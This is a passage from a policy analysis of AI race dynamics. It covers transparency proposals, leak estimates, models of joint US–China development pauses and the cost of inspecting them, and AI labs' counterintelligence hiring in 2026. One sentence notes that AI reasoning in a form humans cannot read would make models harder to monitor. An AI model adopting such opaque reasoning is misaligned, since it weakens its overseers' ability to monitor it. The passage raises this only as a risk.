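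Arrow worried that companies would not invest in ideas that competitors could use at once. The AI Futures Project wants that effect, because a company that must share every new algorithm has little reason to race for one. One example in its transparency plan is AI that reasons in a form humans cannot read. Many researchers think this would make models harder to monitor, but each company has a reason to explore it before a competitor does. If all research were public, a company that developed it would take on the safety risk for an advantage that lasted only until competitors read about the work.

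The plan also expresses doubt that secrecy would work. It estimates that about 67% of algorithmic progress would leak to secret projects under full openness, 47% if researchers worked inside a guarded site but could come and go, and 14% even if they could not leave or send messages out. These are very rough guesses from people who say they are not security experts.

Under a mutual pause, neither country needs a lead to stop. In Gan's scenario, a 12-month joint pause reduces the risk about as much as a pause by the leader alone, but a joint pause can last longer. After a 24-month joint pause, the risk is 7%, again assuming that the first country to finish ends the danger from the other.

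However, a joint pause becomes harder to maintain over time. Both sides keep buying chips, so in Gan's equations the time a cheating follower needs to catch up falls by more than half over two years. Inspectors then have to detect cheating sooner, which costs more. In Gan's main example, the cost of monitoring exceeds the benefit of cooperation after about 19 months. Halving that cost extends this to 32 months. Plan A's pause lasts about five years, so it would need much cheaper monitoring or larger benefits from cooperation than the example assumes.

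If all of a country's research were public, inspectors could check it more easily. But openness would also make the two countries more equal, which would give them less time to respond to cheating. Deterring a follower that is six months behind, but has as much compute as the leader and does all its own research, would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example.

Other critics doubt that the two countries would sign. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that a shared fear of AI would not settle who keeps the technological lead or who inspects military sites. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has no procedure for resolving disputes. In one episode, the two presidents shout and bargain until they agree to ban a new kind of AI. The essay also warns that governments could read almost everything people do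 with AI, and questions whether a confident China would see a need for such an intrusive deal.

Chan's written testimony to the House committee on China gives some support to the last doubt. He wrote that Chinese policymakers want to use AI across many industries and are not aiming for artificial general intelligence. A government that wants to use AI widely may not think being several months behind is dangerous.

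One of Plan A's authors replied that the side that is falling behind usually has more reason to want a deal, so the United States will want a deal more if China catches up. Anthropic similarly expects talks with China to go best while the US lead is large. Both proposals therefore treat a lead as useful in negotiations, but they differ on whether the leader should then give much of it up. The METR employee who welcomed open research admitted that it would wipe out valuable company secrets and "a huge chunk" of the US lead.

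Openness also has critics who care mainly about safety. One commenter on the announcement of Plan A wanted the law to ban researchers from sharing new algorithms, since somebody might publish one that makes superhuman AI possible on modest hardware. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, answered that such secrecy might help but would also make public discussion of the risks worse.

### What developers did in 2026

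Leading developers responded to copying by spending more on security, and much of the visible effort went into watching people. None published its research or paused because of copying. Anthropic hired 33 people for counterintelligence work in 2026 by mid-November, up from 14 in 2025 and 9 in 2024 (Ma, 2026, *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence*). OpenAI's count rose from 9 in 2025 to 22, according to figures from the recruitment data firm Revelio Labs (Huxiu, 2026, *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家*).

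According to Huxiu, OpenAI was looking for an investigator with three years' experience in early 2024 and offered at most $275,000 a year. A recent advertisement asked for eight years' experience and a US security clearance, and offered up to $500,000 plus shares. The new hire would look for threats from employees, outside attackers and suppliers.

*AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Financial Times investigation published in November. OpenAI has recruited from the CIA and closed off parts of its offices. Anthropic has hired from US intelligence agencies for jobs that involve watching its own staff. At Meta, even senior vice-presidents need permission to enter the building where its most advanced AI team works. Anthropic told investors that people using false identities had applied for jobs and that foreign states might pressure employees.

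These measures mainly protect insights, because a spy among the staff can pass on research findings without moving a large file. They might catch some of the people who leak insights, but it isn't possible to tell from the published figures whether leaks have slowed. OpenAI and Anthropic also remain exposed to government hackers, according to the security reviews reported in December.

### Knowing about copying and suspecting it

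Developers have proof of only a few cases of copying. In January 2026, a US court convicted former Google engineer Linwei Ding of stealing more than 2,000 pages about the company's AI chips and infrastructure, according to Splice Today's *America's AI Boom Comes With a National Security Question*. The conviction does not prove that the theft helped a Chinese developer make faster progress. Anthropic's records of distillation are detailed, but outsiders cannot check them.

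Other evidence supports only suspicion. In October, OpenAI found a recording device behind a television in an executive meeting room. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) treats it as an alleged attempt to record, and nobody has shown that a rival learned anything from it. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) asserts that all leading US developers are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning that the Chinese Communist Party has spies in them. That may be right, but it doesn't show how much the spies pass on. The new counterintelligence jobs show that companies are worried, but they don't show that secrets have been lost.

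A rival that relies on leaks and one that does all its own research can both stay six months behind for years, so the leader can make a serious mistake about which it faces. Suppose the leader believes that leaks supply most of the rival's progress and pauses for nine months. If it is right, it restarts about three weeks of work ahead. If the rival was doing all its own research, the leader restarts three months behind. If the leader instead wrongly believes that the rival does its own research, it misses the chance to pause. It may also fail to protect its lead, since it has little reason to spend more on security if it attributes the narrow gap to the rival's talent.
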